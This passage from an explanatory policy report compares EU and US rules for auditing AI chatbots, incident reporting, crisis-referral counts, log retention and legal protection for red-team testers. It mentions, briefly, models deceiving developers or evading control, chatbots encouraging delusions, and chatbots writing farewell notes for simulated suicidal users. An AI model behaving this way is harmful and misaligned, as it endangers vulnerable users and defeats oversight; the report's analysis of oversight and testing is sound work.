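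The public might also learn something about the conversations through the DSA's advertising rules. OpenAI began showing advertisements in European versions of ChatGPT a week before the designation, and it must now publish a repository of them. Olaizola Rosenblat explains that advertisers supply "context hints", which describe the conversations where their products may be relevant. If the repository included these hints, the public could see whether a company had asked to advertise beside conversations about illness or trouble at home. OpenAI may argue that the duty to disclose covers only advertisements aimed at groups of people, not those aimed at topics.

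These rules do not apply to apps with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU. That probably exempts many small companion apps, where a larger share of users may be in crisis than on ChatGPT.

### Audits of frontier developers in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, but does not require an independent audit. Illinois's SB 315, which the legislature passed in 2026, requires an independent audit every year from 2028. IAPP's *A view from DC a bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* calls this requirement the main difference between the Illinois bill and similar laws in California and New York.

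The FRONTIER Act would make such audits national. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The bill would place extra duties on two groups of developers, defined by their revenue and spending over the previous three years.

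| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Annual audit of whether the company follows its own safety plan |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same audit, plus continuing assessment of whether its safeguards are adequate |

The auditor would have access to the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit. The company could require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and could restrict copying and note-taking. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and payment could not depend on the findings. The company would publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit. It would have to justify its redactions and send the government an unredacted copy, so officials could check whether the redactions hid anything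 important.

The continuing assessment would be more demanding. A very large developer would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce. The organisation would report at least every six months and would have to describe any important limits on what it could see. It would send each report to the government and the company at the same time, which would make it harder for a company to soften the findings before the regulator read them, as OpenAI was able to do with the report on the Hugging Face breach.

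However, the standard for this assessment is vague. Safeguards are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. An assessor might have to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of an engineered pandemic, and the bill contains no method for doing so. Two competent organisations could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

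The bill had not become law by late November 2026, when Goyal and colleagues still described federal audit requirements as proposals. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte said that month that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the bill could be part of a package ready for a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the outside audits but has not endorsed the whole bill.

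If passed, the bill would also bar states from imposing new transparency, audit or incident-reporting requirements on developers for catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). The summary names SB 53, SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act as the kind of law affected. States could still protect minors and regulate how people and businesses use AI, so California's law on companion chatbots would probably survive.

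Two California bills from 2025 concerned AI auditors. SB 813 originally proposed that the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and that developers of certified models gain a defence against some injury lawsuits. That defence could persuade companies to accept an audit, but it would also make a lenient certificate more harmful, because an injured user might then find it harder to win in court. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. The register could make it easier to exclude bad auditors.

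### Why these audits would miss everyday harm

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, certain serious acts that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. SB 53 uses nearly the same definition.

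Harm from ordinary conversations is usually spread over many separate incidents. A chatbot that contributed to one suicide a week would contribute to 52 in a year, but none would count towards this threshold. The company could still have excellent safeguards against biological weapons, follow its safety plan and pass every audit.

The scope of the audit also limits what the auditor can see. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor can demand only what is reasonably necessary to check compliance with the company's plan for catastrophic risks. That might include some users' conversations, such as those the company's software flagged for questions about nerve agents. The auditor could use these to check whether staff responded as the plan required, but not to estimate how often the chatbot encourages delusions, because software designed to detect questions about weapons would not have flagged conversations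 involving delusions.

Lawmakers have good reasons to treat catastrophes separately. Nobody can measure the rate of an event that has never happened, so an auditor has to examine procedures instead. Everyday harms happen often enough to count, and auditing procedures is a poor substitute for counting them. For example, a company's staff may follow a well-written protocol for suicidal users while its software fails to detect half of the people in danger.

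### What companies must report as an incident

Incident reports could reveal failures that happen between audits, depending on how serious an event must be before a company has to report it. The table compares three sets of rules.

| Rules | Events that count | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Theft of model weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
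| FRONTIER Act | The same, but theft of weights and loss of control count even if nobody is hurt | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incidents, including one person's death or serious harm to their health | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Goyal and colleagues point out that SB 53 did not require a report on the Hugging Face breach, because nobody died or was injured. The breach would probably have counted as a loss of control under the FRONTIER Act. But the bill does not define that term, so a company could argue that it had never lost control of a model it was able to shut down.

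Only the European rules have a threshold low enough to include the death of a single chatbot user. A developer would still need to learn of the death and find a reasonable link to its model. If the user's family did not know about the conversations, the developer might never learn of the death.

The FRONTIER Act would also let members of the public report incidents confidentially, but the same definition would apply, so dangerous advice that a parent found in a teenager's chats would not count as an incident. Lowering the threshold would produce more reports, but, as with voluntary reports of drug side effects, they could not be used to calculate how often incidents happen.

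### California's count of crisis referrals

California's SB 243 is the only American law in the table that requires companies to report a count from ordinary conversations. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Since January 2026, operators have needed a protocol to stop their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must report their protocols each year, along with the number of referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data, and the reports can't contain personal information.

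The number of referrals is a poor measure of safety because it leaves out people who needed a referral and did not get one. The table shows two hypothetical apps that would report the same number.

| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a user in crisis | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Share in which the app gives a referral | 90% | 30% |
| Referrals reported to the state | 90,000 | 90,000 |
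| Crises without a referral | 10,000 | 210,000 |

A year-to-year change in referrals would be just as ambiguous. Referrals could rise because more users were in crisis, because the software became better at recognising them, or because it began showing a helpline number to anyone who mentioned feeling tired. A referral also does not make the rest of the reply safe. Transluce found chatbots that urged simulated users to seek help and then wrote farewell notes for them.

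The state would learn far more if operators also had to report the total number of conversations and estimate, from a random sample, how many crises they missed. SB 243 requires operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, so they should already have some of the expertise needed to make that estimate. An outside auditor could check the estimate with planted conversations.

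SB 243's coverage may also be a problem. The law exempts bots that only provide customer service, but it does not specify which general-purpose assistants it covers. ChatGPT can hold a long and intimate conversation, but OpenAI could argue that it is not meant for companionship. If each company can decide whether the definition fits its product, some may disclose nothing, as many employers did in New York.

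### Keeping logs and deleting personal data

An auditor can examine only the conversations that a company still has, and privacy law limits how long a company can keep them. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company may keep personal data no longer than its purpose requires, and must usually erase it when the person asks. Conversations about suicide also reveal health information, which gets extra protection. There are exceptions, including for legal obligations, lawsuits and some research, but a company can't keep everything just because an auditor might want it later.

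The AI Act leaves this conflict partly unresolved. It requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, unless other laws, in particular data protection law, provide otherwise. The FRONTIER Act would require companies to keep unredacted audit reports for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards. This requirement would not preserve the chatbot's replies to users.

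Suppose a company deletes conversations after 30 days and an auditor visits once a year. The auditor could sample only about 8% of the year's conversations. If an update in March made the chatbot encourage delusions and the company fixed the problem in May, an auditor visiting in December would find no trace of it in the remaining conversations.

A company could delete almost all its conversations and still keep enough to measure how often a failure occurs. If it had 10 billion conversations a year and kept a random 1 in 1,000, the sample would contain 10 million. A failure that occurred in 1 in 50,000 conversations would appear about 200 times, enough to estimate its frequency to within about 14%. The company could store the sample separately, open it only to auditors, and delete the other 99.9% on schedule.

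Leaving out conversations that users delete could bias the sample, as the court recognised in the New York copyright case, but keeping them would override the wishes of people who thought their words were gone. A compromise would be to run the counting software on every conversation before deletion and keep only the totals. Nobody could then use the deleted conversations to check the software for mistakes, or recount them with a better definition of a crisis.

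An inquiry into one person's death needs that person's whole history, which a random sample would almost certainly not contain. A law could let a regulator or coroner order a company to preserve a single account as soon as somebody reports a serious incident. Such an order would be much narrower than the preservation order in the copyright case. It would work only if the report arrived before the company's ordinary deletion deadline.

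### Legal protection for outside testers

Researchers who test a chatbot without the company's permission may break its terms of service, which usually forbid attempts to get around safeguards. A researcher who sends hundreds of messages about suicide or weapons looks much like someone misusing the product, and the company can close the researcher's account. In the United States, researchers also worry about being sued under laws against hacking and against bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works.

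In a precedent from social media, Meta disabled researchers' access to its products rather than let them collect data independently, according to Masiello, whose firm advises AI companies.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for researchers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). A legal safe harbour would be a company's promise not to sue researchers who test its products in good faith and follow set rules, such as reporting dangerous flaws before publishing them. A technical safe harbour would be a promise not to suspend their accounts for such tests. More than 100 researchers supported the idea in an open letter.

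Companies may object that criminals could claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the legal promise would protect only people who had followed the rules, which a company or court could judge afterwards. This works less well for blocking accounts, because a company has to decide immediately whether to block someone who asks how to make a poison. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could approve testers in advance, and that testers who lose their accounts should have an independent appeal.

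Another attempt to protect testers failed in October 2024. US copyright law bans bypassing technical locks, and the Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research into AI bias and other harmful outputs. It concluded that researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' terms and control over accounts, which an exemption would not change.

In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard promise that AI companies can make to good-faith researchers. Adoption has so far been voluntary. None of the laws in the table gives uninvited testers a general right to break a chatbot's terms of service. The DSA gives vetted researchers a right to data, but not permission to attack a model's safeguards.

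An auditor measuring a failure rate may need protection from account suspension more than protection from lawsuits. Suppose a company's software closes any account that receives three dangerous replies, and an auditor plans to send 300 prompts from each of ten accounts. The accounts that received dangerous replies soonest would be closed first and contribute the fewest results. If the auditor then averaged only the accounts that completed all 300 prompts, the chatbot would seem to fail less than 1% of the time, whatever its true failure rate.
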